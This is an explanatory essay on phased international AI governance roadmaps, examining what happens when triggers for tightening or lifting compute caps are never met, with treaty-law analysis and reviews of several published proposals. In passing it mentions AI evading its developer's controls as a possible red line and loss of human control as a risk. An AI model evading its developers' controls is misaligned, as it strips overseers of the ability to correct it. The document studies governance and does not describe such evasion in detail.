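# Default outcomes in international AI roadmaps when the conditions for the next phase are never met

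## Phases, triggers and the meaning of an unmet condition

Researchers, advocacy groups and some governments have proposed ways for states to cooperate on advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. The proposals range from regular talks between officials to treaties that would stop anyone from training more powerful models. Few drafters expect states to accept the strongest measures at once, so many proposals are roadmaps divided into phases, each with its own commitments. A trigger is the event, finding, date or vote that moves everyone from one phase to the next.

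A roadmap's default outcome, or fallback, is the rule that applies if the trigger for the next phase never occurs. Some drafters write the fallback into the text. When they don't, the outcome depends on general treaty law and the strength of the parties.

In a hypothetical roadmap, five states, including the two with the strongest AI industries, agree to start with talks. Their officials meet twice a year and set up a channel for reporting serious AI accidents. (The United States and China agreed to roughly this kind of talks in September 2026, in a dialogue on what Washington calls "super intelligence", though the US Treasury Secretary's remarks in VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) left open whether the incident channel was working by mid-November.) Once the five states have agreed on a reporting form, a notification phase begins. Each state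 now tells the others before any company on its territory starts a training run above 10^26 FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Once "the parties are satisfied that verification is adequate", the last phase begins, with a compute cap of 10^27 FLOP on any single training run. Inspectors check the chips, so the cap is a verified limit, meaning that other states can check whether it is being observed.

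Published plans are also divided into phases. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out numbered phases leading to an international AI agency, from first evaluations of frontier models, to a network of national AI safety institutes, to safeguards that states would work out at the AI summits.

Drafters have practical reasons to divide a roadmap into phases. The political will for the last phase usually does not exist at the start. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, admit this about their draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would halt progress toward AI that is much smarter than people at every cognitive task, and they add a staged version that builds up from present conditions to the full agreement.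 The tools for checking compliance are not ready either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists building and stress-testing prototypes among the tasks still open. States also may not yet know enough to pick a limit. The countries that signed the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer were in that position, and they committed to research before cuts.

But a condition like "verification is adequate" can become harder to meet while the parties are working toward it. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer states delay, the more likely it becomes that AI hardware spreads, supply chains loosen and AI speeds up its own development, any of which would undercut monitoring. The report on verification mechanisms adds that better algorithms and distributed training (splitting one run across many sites) could also make checking much harder.

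### Four ways a trigger fails

Four different problems can keep the invented roadmap out of its last phase.

A condition may never be met because engineers fail to build inspection tools that work, or because chips spread faster than anyone can count them. Drafters can also set a condition that is politically unrealistic. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper on how such agreements end, Finke (2026) considers making the creation of one global AI project a condition for relaxing limits. He doubts the project would be created, because it would need perhaps unprecedented coordination and could become powerful compared with any single state.

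The parties may dispute whether the condition holds. For example, one government's inspectors may call the tools adequate while another's disagree. Finke sees a trade-off between conditions that track the real danger but are hard to judge and conditions that everybody can check, such as a date, but that track the danger badly. Companies that want a limit removed will also work to satisfy the condition whatever its intent, and somebody who wants the limit to stay could, in one of Finke's examples, deliberately provoke AI incidents. Disputes over legal status can last for decades. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many parties still do not recognise the withdrawal.

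There may be nobody with the authority to declare that the condition is met. The phrase "the parties are satisfied" doesn't specify a committee, chair or voting rule. All five governments could privately think the tools are adequate and the cap would still not start, because nobody's statement that the condition was met would have legal force.

Lastly, a party may block the decision. A decider exists and the facts may be plain, but one member withholds a vote the decision needs. If the five states must be unanimous, each has a veto. A government can use it because it dislikes the cap, or because it wants something unrelated in exchange, such as a tariff cut.

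A sharper definition of the condition reduces disputes over whether it has been met, appointing a body to decide supplies the missing authority, and majority voting removes the veto. None of these helps if the condition is never met. A rule for what happens if the next phase has not been triggered by a given date covers all four cases, because nobody has to establish why the trigger failed.

### Tightening conditions and lifting conditions

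The invented roadmap moves from loose rules to strict ones, so it depends on tightening conditions, which must hold before rules become stricter. In other roadmaps, states begin with a halt or a low compute cap and relax it once researchers can show, for example, that more powerful systems will stay under human control. This requirement is a lifting condition, which must hold before existing restrictions loosen or end.

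If the condition is never met and the roadmap has no provision for that case, AI development stays unrestricted under a tightening condition and restricted under a lifting condition.

The same fact can therefore produce opposite results. If nobody ever finds a reliable way to test whether a powerful model is safe, companies can go on training whatever they like under a roadmap in which reliable tests trigger the cap, but the cap stays in place under a roadmap in which reliable tests end it. The type of condition also affects who has to persuade whom. Under a tightening condition, governments that want limits must win every remaining decision, while their opponents need only stall. Under a lifting condition, governments that want to resume development must persuade the cautious ones, who can block it by doing nothing.

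Finke calls any condition for raising the compute limit a relaxation condition, and treats each rise as the move from one phase of the agreement to the next. The extreme case is a termination condition, which ends the agreement for good. He draws a contrast with the ozone convention, whose signatories put off restrictions until they knew more. Because AI develops so much faster than the ozone layer thinned, he suggests that states could have restrictions in force from the start and put off setting the terms for relaxing them.

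A cap in FLOP restricts only one of the things that make a model capable. Training methods and data keep improving, so a model trained at the cap in ten years should be more capable than one trained at the cap today, as Finke and Scher and colleagues both note. A cap that stays in place by default therefore loses some of its effect every year. It also lasts only while states comply, and Finke expects a state with too little freedom within the agreement to be more likely to break it. If the conditions for tightening are never met, there is no similar tendency for the outcome to correct itself. Governments could still regulate at home, but the roadmap would not oblige them to.

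### The reversion point

Negotiators care about defaults long before any deadline, because a default sets the reversion point: what each party has if negotiations produce nothing.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978) gave an early formal statement of this idea in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, which models an official who wants the largest possible school budget and puts a single figure to a referendum. If voters reject it, a fallback budget applies, usually one set by law. For example, the deciding voter might ideally spend $10 million and dislike overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback is $8 million, she will accept anything up to $12 million. If it is zero, she will accept anything up to $20 million, because that is as far from her ideal as zero is. In both cases the official proposes the maximum and the vote passes, so the fallback determines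 how much the district spends even though it never takes effect.

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, only one official can make proposals, and there is only one vote. States can make counter-offers, so the effect is probably weaker in diplomacy, but it should run in the same direction. A government that could live comfortably with no cap has little reason to accept a strict one, but a government that dreads an unlimited race will concede a lot to avoid it.

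The reversion point also changes once cooperation is under way. In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, Scharpf (1988) tried to explain why the European Community and German federalism kept policies that had stopped working well. He observed that before a joint system exists, failure to agree leaves every government free to act alone. Once a system exists and needs unanimity to change its rules, failure to agree leaves the old rules in place as long as even one member prefers them. States waiting on a tightening condition still have the freedom to act alone, at least over the limits in question, while states waiting on a lifting condition have already given it up. Scharpf's argument is strongest where members cannot leave, and he notes that Charles de Gaulle and Margaret Thatcher won significant changes from the Community by keeping open the possibility of leaving. Whether a party to an AI treaty could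 do the same depends partly on the law.

### What treaty law puts in the gap

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the general rules on treaties. It covers binding treaties between states, so it does not apply where officials have only issued a joint statement or agreed to talk. The United States has signed but never ratified it, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

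Article 25 matters most when the next phase tightens restrictions. Suppose the compute cap in the invented roadmap needs a new treaty, and the five states have signed one that still lacks enough ratifications. They may apply it provisionally only if the treaty provides for this or they have agreed to it in another way. Unless they have agreed on a different rule, any of them can end provisional application for itself by notifying the others that it does not intend to join. Without an agreement on provisional application, the cap binds none of them. The signatories then have only the weaker duty in Article 18 to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and a signatory that has not ratified can end that duty by making clear that it will not become a party.

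The rules tend to keep existing restrictions in force. Under Article 54, a treaty can end, or a party can withdraw, as the treaty provides or at any time with the consent of all parties. If the condition for lifting the cap is never met and the treaty offers no other way out, one state that wants to keep the cap can hold the other four to it by refusing consent.

Under Article 56, a party cannot leave a treaty that has no provision on termination or withdrawal unless it is clear that the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then it must give at least twelve months' notice. Article 56 may not cover an agreement with a lifting condition, because a clause that ends the whole agreement once some condition holds is, read literally, a provision on termination. Leaving would then require unanimous consent. Where a right of withdrawal does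 exist, Article 44 requires a state to leave the whole treaty or none of it, unless the treaty or the parties provide otherwise. A government that withdrew over the cap alone would also lose the notification system.

That leaves Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances. A state can invoke it only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. Finke thinks a likely case is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories. The argument looks weak because negotiators who had discussed this scenario could hardly claim they did not foresee it. Finke himself plans for it in his paper and recommends a withdrawal clause largely because of it. A state would have the same trouble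 citing the unmet condition itself, since parties who make a cap depend on a condition have presumably considered that it might not be met.

Earlier treaties offer little help with these problems. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017 and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly provide for a state that wants to leave before then.

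### Four questions to put to a proposal

To find out what a roadmap's default outcome is, and whether its drafters chose it, a reader can check the text for four things:

1. Does it name a trigger?
2. Does it name a decider, a person or body with the authority to declare that the trigger has fired?
3. Does it set a deadline?
4. Does it contain the rule that applies if the deadline passes and the trigger has not fired?

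The invented roadmap gets a yes on only the first question. Suppose its drafters add that by 1 January 2030 a technical committee will decide by majority vote whether verification is adequate. The roadmap now gets three yeses, but if the committee has decided nothing by then, a company still cannot tell what it may do on 2 January. The drafters could fix this with one more sentence, saying either that the cap then takes effect anyway or that the notification duty lapses and every state is free again. Both rules are stated fallbacks, though they have opposite consequences for safety.

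A roadmap has a default outcome only if it specifies which phase and limits apply when the conditions for the next phase are never met. A promise to reconvene does not count, because it leaves open which limits bind the parties while they talk. An ordinary withdrawal clause does not count either, because it covers the state that leaves but does not establish which phase the remaining states are in.

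## Proposals in which a condition must be met before rules tighten

A roadmap that starts with loose rules needs a way to move to strict ones. Its drafters may trust early phases to build momentum for later ones, or they may make the next phase depend on an expert finding, a crisis or a date. Researchers wrote all the roadmaps discussed below, and no state has signed any of them. Governments may still copy from them in serious negotiations, and would then copy their omissions too.

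### Momentum from earlier phases

Scher and colleagues want a treaty that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. In an appendix they sketch how the United States and China could get there in six phases, which they call stages:

1. The two heads of state issue a joint declaration. They rule out certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start research on verification.
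2. Officials open secure channels, give notice of training runs above an agreed size and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems.
3. The two governments lead negotiations on the treaty's limits and test ways of checking how chips are being used.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Countries work on the problems they would have to solve before anyone could build superintelligence safely.
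6. They apply the solutions.

Rules tighten between phases 3 and 4, but the appendix specifies no trigger for that step, no body to declare a phase complete, no dates and no fallback. If negotiations stall in phase 3, the two governments keep their secure channels, notices and yearly reports for as long as both choose to, and the roadmap does not limit the size of models that companies in either country train. A government that then paused alone would gain little. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US pause might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think a joint pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next closest developer overtook them.

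Scher and colleagues set short deadlines within the treaty itself. If one party questions another's conduct, the second has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days, but they chose a shorter period because digital developments can spread quickly. That reasoning also supports a deadline for phase 4. They say delay makes monitoring harder, so a year of stalled negotiation should do much more harm than five extra days in a dispute.

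The paper presents its appendix as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation, so the appendix would not be expected to contain fallback clauses. The paper also lists funding research on trigger points for safety measures among the things governments could do now, which acknowledges that someone still has to work out the triggers.

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge relies on momentum more openly. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, he describes four paths: domestic regulation, an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an agreement on exports of advanced AI chips, and a partnership of the United States and its allies to train the largest models. The path to the agency ends with monitoring and trial inspections of data centres. He gives no condition for moving from one phase to the next and no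 date after 2025, when he expected governments to run the first evaluations.

Belfield expects each phase to lead to another. He thinks early arrangements will create pressure to close loopholes and harmonise standards, because AI companies will not want to file the same information in a dozen formats and governments will not want other countries to undercut their rules. The IAEA's history gives this view some support. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. It now carries out intrusive inspections, and 178 of the 193 UN member states belong to it.

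But the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency was founded in 1957, and AI policymakers may not have that long. Belfield also mentions that in the 1990s the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because companies feared losing trade secrets. The convention still has no such protocol. AI companies have many trade secrets too, and inspectors in their data centres would raise the same fear.

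Belfield offers only a forecast of what would happen if the last phase of the chip path never came. Governments would first set up a registry of advanced chips, which could begin with reports from just six companies. They would then audit suppliers to catch smuggling, and later require security features on the chips. They would withhold the chips from states that stay out of the International AI Agency only in the last phase. He wrote in September 2024 that policymakers need not commit to the agency or the chip agreement "any time soon", and that the United States and its allies would very probably strengthen their export controls whatever happened.

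Export controls are therefore the default on this path if the last phase never begins. Belfield points out that these controls cut China off from advanced chips, whereas the agreement would let states loosen them in return for verifiable assurances. If he is right, delay would hurt China and give it a reason to want the last phase. But Washington can relax its own controls at any time, so other states cannot rely on them staying in place, and China has a reason to wait for a friendlier administration.

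### Findings by experts

The partnership has the clearest condition of Belfield's four paths. Participating states pool money for a cluster of chips and train a frontier model on it as a pilot. If they deem the pilot successful, they buy the next generation of chips and train a larger model. Belfield expects such a decision every one to two years. If the project goes well, the rules would later tighten for private developers. Chip makers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, perhaps exclusively, so private developers would have to join it or settle for smaller models.

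Belfield considers decisions by consensus, by majority and by votes weighted by funding, but thinks it more likely that the US government would decide, after notifying or consulting the others. That would settle who judges the pilot, but not the criteria. The pilot is meant to show that the project is feasible and to produce a frontier model, and it could also demonstrate strict risk assessment. A pilot that produced a powerful model after careless testing might therefore be judged a success or a failure. If the US government judged it a failure, the path has no next step, and the largest training runs would presumably stay with the few companies that carry them out now.

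Belfield's path for domestic regulation does include a default, but only for individual training runs. Regulators may in time require a developer to show beforehand that a run is acceptably safe, and the run should not go ahead if the evidence does not satisfy them. The condition for introducing this rule is much looser. He expects it to come "over time" as AI systems become more capable and the risks grow, which leaves each government to decide when the rule is needed. The default has no effect until a government introduces it.

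In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that avoids part of this problem because most of its rules would apply from the start. They think it could work only with the United States and China as parties. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test new models, would set a compute threshold, and developers above it would undergo audits of their models, security and management. Institutes or other public bodies would test each model during development, with access to its inner workings. If the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of human control, another malfunction or malicious use, the states should ensure that its development pauses.

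The condition therefore applies only to the pause. If the institutes never find an unacceptable risk, the audits continue, cloud companies keep reporting how much computation their customers use, and states keep monitoring the chip supply. This is much better than a stalled phase 3 in the appendix by Scher and colleagues, where no developer has to accept an audit.

Deciding when the audits apply takes little judgement, because anyone with access to the records can count the operations in a training run. The threshold is harder to settle. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a factor of ten thousand, and they leave the choice to the institutes. The threshold also goes out of date as algorithms improve. An earlier draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would have states review it at least once a year, and other researchers have suggested a review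 every couple of months. If the institutes cannot agree on a revision, the old threshold presumably stays, and the models that can be trained without an audit become more capable each year.

The trigger for the pause is less clear. Scholefield and colleagues write that institutes should be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. Suppose an institute tests whether a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, and the results are ambiguous. The institute is not convinced that the model is safe, but cannot determine that it is dangerous. Development stops if the developer has to convince the institute, but continues if the institute has to establish the danger.

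Ambiguous results will probably be common. The UK's AI Security Institute has stated that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also report an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is very different from helping a non-expert make a weapon. He wants tests whose results would be enough to persuade policymakers and the public, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create bioweapons. But the trial would take time, and development would continue until the result came in.

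Miotti and Wasil would require developers to supply affirmative evidence that their model is safe, so an ambiguous result would lead to a pause. Scholefield and colleagues report the disagreement over who should bear the burden of proof without settling it. They say institutes may ask for a safety case, meaning a range of evidence that risks stay below a set level. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses a figure of this kind, a goal of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. Because institutes would not have to ask for a safety case, doubt could count against the developer in some countries but not in others, and companies would have a reason to develop their models wherever the institute asks for least.

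The treaty also has no rule for resolving disagreements between institutes. They would probably have to accept one another's results, because an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own jurisdiction. If China's institute doubted a clearance given in the United States, it would be unable to test the model or vote on the clearance. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states. An inspector could check whether a company had declared its training runs, but would not decide whether the risk was acceptable.

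It is also unclear who orders the pause. In the abstract, a network of institutes has the authority to pause development, but in the recommendations, states are ultimately responsible for enforcement, including pauses. A government could therefore fail to act on an alarming finding from its own institute, or pressure the institute into finding nothing. Development would then continue as if the condition had never been met, and the other parties might not learn why.

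### A recognised crisis

Scholefield and colleagues worry that the public and policymakers may respond only to concrete harm, so they recommend that companies report harmful incidents and that citizens be able to report them too. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), who work with the London policy institute Chatham House, base their strategy on that possibility. They argue that binding cooperation on advanced AI is close to impossible at present because the United States prefers to shield its industry from regulation and China cannot accept outside access to its companies' models and training methods. A crisis might change this by shortening the time for decisions and making them harder to block.

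Wilkinson and colleagues propose that states prepare "off-the-shelf" treaties before a crisis. States would settle the core of a draft, including its scope, main obligations and general approach to compliance. They would build the rest from modules matched to the crisis and rely on existing bodies for enforcement where possible. The model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which brought hydrofluorocarbons under the ozone treaty's controls. A US-led draft was ready years before governments agreed on the amendment, and Wilkinson and colleagues credit the draft with speeding up the agreement. States could also agree in advance on red lines, meaning levels or types of risk that they consider unacceptable. Crossing one would activate a protocol, such as threat reporting when somebody uses AI to design a biological weapon.

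A crisis can act as a trigger only if governments agree that it is happening and what kind of crisis it is. Wilkinson and colleagues studied three recent shocks. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks, and the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 led to stronger national cyber authorities. COVID-19, which killed an estimated 19 to 36 million people, produced little or no lasting international machinery for similar threats. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to disputed origins, politicised expertise and the ease of blaming particular actors. The World Health Organization had also weakened before the pandemic and had no means of enforcement.

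An AI crisis could easily look more like the pandemic than the bank failures. If an AI system shut down a power grid, governments might argue for months over whether the cause was the model, the company that installed it or a foreign attacker. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies hold most of the data on how AI systems fail, so governments would get the evidence late and from companies with a stake in the findings. One government could decide that the red line had been crossed while another called the event an ordinary outage.

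The proposal includes a partial remedy. Governments would give their AI safety institutes formal mandates to respond to crises and set up domestic emergency powers with triggers defined in advance, so someone in each country would have the authority to decide. Use of the draft treaty between countries would still depend on political will at the time, as the proposal acknowledges. Meanwhile, existing bodies such as the Financial Stability Board could extend their own crisis arrangements to AI without waiting for states to agree. This would be a limited fallback if a crisis came and states had not adopted the treaty, though an institution's protocol could hardly impose a compute cap on a major power.

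If no recognised crisis comes, the draft treaty goes unused. Little is lost if this is because advanced AI turns out to be manageable. But the treaty may still be needed if harm builds up slowly, without a single event that every government feels at once. Wilkinson and colleagues mention climate change, where commitments still fall short of the problem, and accept that AI could follow a similar course even after a dramatic event.

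Third, the crisis may come too late. Scher and colleagues expect far harder control problems to appear only once AI systems are so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, a treaty that depends on such a failure would be triggered only after recovery was impossible. Governments could reduce this danger by setting the red lines well short of disaster, for example at a test result showing that a model evades its developer's controls. They would then depend on experts to interpret the test, and would face the same questions about ambiguous evidence and split opinions as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

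### Dates

Scheduling phases by date avoids arguments over evidence. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), by Thibault Camelli and Joris de Mooij of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposes that the Dialogue, a yearly UN forum, produce a Global AI Governance Roadmap in 24 months. In the scoping phase, months 0 to 6, governments would consult, map existing initiatives and endorse the headings of six annexes. Months 6 to 18 would be for exploration, with thematic meetings, an interim report and technical briefs on matters such as safety thresholds. In months 18 to 24, governments would negotiate the final text and submit it to the General Assembly. If the count starts in January 2026, when the plan came out, scoping ended in July 2026 and the final text is due in January 2028.

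The plan has a timetable, and UN member states keep control of the outcome, but it has no rule for a missed date. If governments do not endorse the annexes in the first period, the plan does not specify whether exploration starts anyway, scoping continues or the disputed annexes are dropped. Delay is plausible because the UN gave the forum no new money from its regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and existing staff. The forum is also designed not to negotiate, while the last phase of the plan calls for a negotiated text.

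Camelli and de Mooij's "minimum viable Roadmap" is the nearest thing to a fallback. It would have a short introduction, commitments on risks, benefits and the alignment of rules, and six annexes that serve as non-binding frameworks. A small follow-up mechanism would carry on the work. The plan is less ambitious and so less likely to fail, but governments would still have to agree to it. If they refused, nothing would happen automatically, and they would return to the arrangements that Camelli and de Mooij describe at the outset, in which the European Union has binding tests for some systems, the United States relies on executive orders and voluntary disclosure, and many states cannot test models at all.

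Little in this plan would restrict AI developers directly, so a missed date would delay preparatory work rather than a compute cap. The first annex is a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure. Other roadmaps need something like it before inspectors or institutes in different countries can compare their findings, so a delay at the UN could hold up a trigger in one of those roadmaps.

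The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal that researchers and advocacy groups launched in September 2025, has a simpler timetable. It asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. The deadline can put pressure on ministers and give journalists a reason to ask questions, but missing it has no legal effect because the appeal placed no duty on any government.

### Why the drafters leave out a fallback

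The drafters give several reasons for leaving details unspecified. Scher and colleagues say that the path of negotiations is inherently difficult to predict. Belfield calls each of his paths "stylized" and wants to contribute to a debate that he expects to last years or decades. Scholefield and colleagues expect further research to settle the precise provisions, and want a structure flexible enough to incorporate the results. Camelli and de Mooij, writing about six months before the forum's first meeting, recommended a process that small delegations could manage and that would not alarm the major powers. These are sensible reasons for leaving numbers and institutions open, but they don't explain why a plan with conditions has no rule for an unmet one. Uncertainty about whether the conditions will be met on time is a reason to include such a rule.

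Wilkinson and colleagues come closer to a political explanation. They argue that in quiet times, states can support preparations more easily if they put off the hard questions about enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until the treaty is about to enter into force. This probably makes drafting easier, but it also leaves those questions for the crisis, when Wilkinson and colleagues themselves say leaders have little time and should not negotiate from scratch. They ask for general agreement on compliance at the drafting stage, which helps, but a default outcome is useful only if it is specific.

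A likelier reason for omitting a fallback is political, though none of the proposals mentions it. The fallback determines what happens if the condition is never met, so it would be among the most contested lines in the text. If the compute cap took effect on a fixed date whether or not the tools were ready, a government with a strong AI industry might refuse to sign. If the plan lapsed instead, governments that want the cap would know that their opponents only had to stall. Without a fallback, both sides can sign, each believing the outcome will favor it. Negotiators in a hurry might reasonably accept that.

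Unlike negotiators, researchers don't need anyone to sign their proposals, so they could set out two or three fallbacks for negotiators to choose from. The texts barely support even a guess about why they don't, but the omission looks more like a habit of the genre than a strategy. Writers who want to show how cooperation could succeed describe the phases of success and leave out what happens if phase 3 lasts for fifteen years.

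The table covers the four questions about trigger, decider, deadline and fallback for each plan. The last column shows what would remain in force if the next phase never came.

| Plan | Trigger | Decider | Deadline | Fallback | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, phases 1 to 4 | None | None | None | None | Secure channels, notices and yearly reports, with no compute cap |
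| Belfield, International AI Agency | None | None | 2025, for the first phase only | None | National rules and cooperation between safety institutes |
| Belfield, chip agreement | None | None | None | None, but he forecasts stricter export controls | Export controls, for as long as Washington and its allies keep them |
| Belfield, US-led partnership | A successful pilot, with no measure of success | Probably the US government | None | None | The largest training runs stay with private companies |
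| Scholefield and colleagues, pause | Institutes determine that a risk is unacceptable | Safety institutes, with enforcement by states | None | None for split or ambiguous findings | Audits, reporting and chip monitoring, with no pause |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, off-the-shelf treaties | A crisis or a crossed red line | Governments at the time | None | Existing institutions use their own crisis protocols, if there is a crisis | An unsigned draft |
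| Camelli and de Mooij | The end of each period, with agreed outputs | UN member states | Months 6, 18 and 24 | None | Existing national rules and voluntary disclosure |

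## Proposals in which a condition must be met before restrictions are lifted

Other roadmaps begin with a halt or a compute cap that is lifted only when a condition is met. If that never happens, the outcome depends on the clauses about duration, amendment and withdrawal, which get much less attention than the cap. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, a halt continues until the United States and China both agree to end it. Finke assumes the same kind of cap, but the agreement he recommends would probably lapse after five to seven years if the parties could not agree on how to continue.

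### How the MIRI draft keeps the halt in force

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want their treaty to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest what leaders might require before lifting the restrictions:

- a strong field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) that has been solving problems for years
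- an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution

Leaders might also want solutions to other problems first, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power.

These suggestions are in the paper's discussion, not in the articles on amendment and duration, so they have no legal force. Neither article would oblige a government to lift the halt if researchers solved alignment. The combined effect of Articles III, IV, XIV and XV is that the halt would continue if alignment were never solved.

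Suppose that in 2050 alignment is still unsolved and one government wants its companies to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the treaty's limit. The treaty has unlimited duration under Article XV, so the government cannot wait for it to expire.

The government could seek an amendment, but under Article XIV only the Executive Council can amend the treaty, and all its members must agree. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and may add others. Any other party can send the Council a recommendation, which the Council must consider but can reject. Every three years the Council must invite all parties to a review conference, but the conference can only assess how the treaty is working. Under Article III, if the Council's members cannot reach consensus, the proposal fails and the existing rules stay. Together with the treaty's unlimited duration, this rule provides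 a stated fallback, which almost all the roadmaps that start with loose rules lack.

Without these clauses, general treaty law would require every party's consent to end the halt. With them, two governments could raise the limits for the whole world, and the other parties could neither block the change nor make it on their own. Scher and colleagues keep the Council small because each new member would add a veto and make the treaty harder to change.

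The government could ask for a higher threshold instead of an amendment. Article IV allows the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's expert staff, to change the FLOP thresholds by the procedure in Article III. The body proposes a change through its Director-General, and any Council member can veto it. In an emergency, when inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change a threshold immediately. The change lasts thirty days and then needs the Council's approval.

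The existing threshold is the default whether a proposed change would loosen or tighten it. Even the emergency procedure, which is clearly meant for tightening, returns to the old limit if the change isn't approved. If someone discovered a far more efficient training method and the Director-General cut the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, either the United States or China could restore the old limit a month later by refusing approval.

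The draft is less clear about ordinary changes. Under Article III, the technical body "proposes" them and the Council needs consensus for any proactive decision, which suggests that a change fails if one member does nothing. Under Article XIV, the technical body "may change" definitions subject to a veto, which suggests that a change succeeds unless a member objects. The difference could matter when a government is distracted or would rather not take a public position. Neither reading would help the government that wants a larger model in 2050, because a member that opposes the change can veto it.

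Under Article IV, the technical body can also make exceptions for particular activities, such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and an exception may permit a supervised training run above the limit. A Council member can veto these exceptions too. Inspectors from both the United States and China must give written approval for each smaller run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

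The remaining option is to withdraw under Article XV, which lets a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, help the other states ensure that it can't build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over or permanently disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. After it leaves, other states may still take "Protective Actions" against it under Article XII, ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware, if they have credible evidence that it is working toward superintelligence.

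A state that withdrew would therefore not regain the freedom it had before it signed. It would have no large AI clusters and would be under threat of attack if it rebuilt them. Scher and colleagues say that these measures go beyond anything they readily found in the withdrawal clauses of earlier treaties.

The clause looks weakest for the United States and China, the two states that matter most. A withdrawing state's chips must go under control that the Executive Council approves, but neither Article III nor Article XV covers the withdrawal of a Council member. If the United States gave notice, it might still have a vote on where its own chips went, and China could hardly seize them without a war. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, including kill switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft. In an online discussion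 of the draft, one of the drafters said they had little confidence in the specific withdrawal terms because the team had no special expertise in that area. The drafter also thought that few states would want to leave, because those outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips or risk having their AI projects disrupted.

Treaties without an end date have not always lasted. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces for an unlimited duration, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Finke's survey includes the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, also unlimited, which the United States left in 2002. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty they propose could fail before alignment is solved. They expect that leaders may have to choose between the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence and the risk of cancelling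 the treaty and building it themselves.

### The argument about an exit

Scher and colleagues designed the halt so that it could last for decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They think a five-year pause, for example, might be much less risky than the current race but might also be too short. Leaders could still end the halt early if they came to believe that a shorter one was enough.

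Critics object that the treaty has no exit plan. The complaint came up in an online argument between supporters of MIRI's halt and supporters of Plan A, a rival approach in which governments would closely control AI development but let it continue more slowly. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describe the version of Plan A that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since published. In that scenario, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions (very rapid cycles of AI improvement), and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of alignment work.

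A defender of the halt replied that the MIRI treaty has as much of an exit as Plan A does. It creates an international body that can change the rules and could make judgement calls once developers began to produce credible safety cases. The defender argued that anything more specific would be artificial, because officials at the time will know more than anyone drafting now. The defender also pointed out that MIRI plainly intends superintelligence to be built eventually and has called never building it a catastrophe.

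A Plan A supporter answered that once the body started approving development, the world would be in Plan A anyway. The supporter objected that the MIRI treaty would slow research on the safety of current kinds of AI, and said this could fairly be called lacking a good exit plan.

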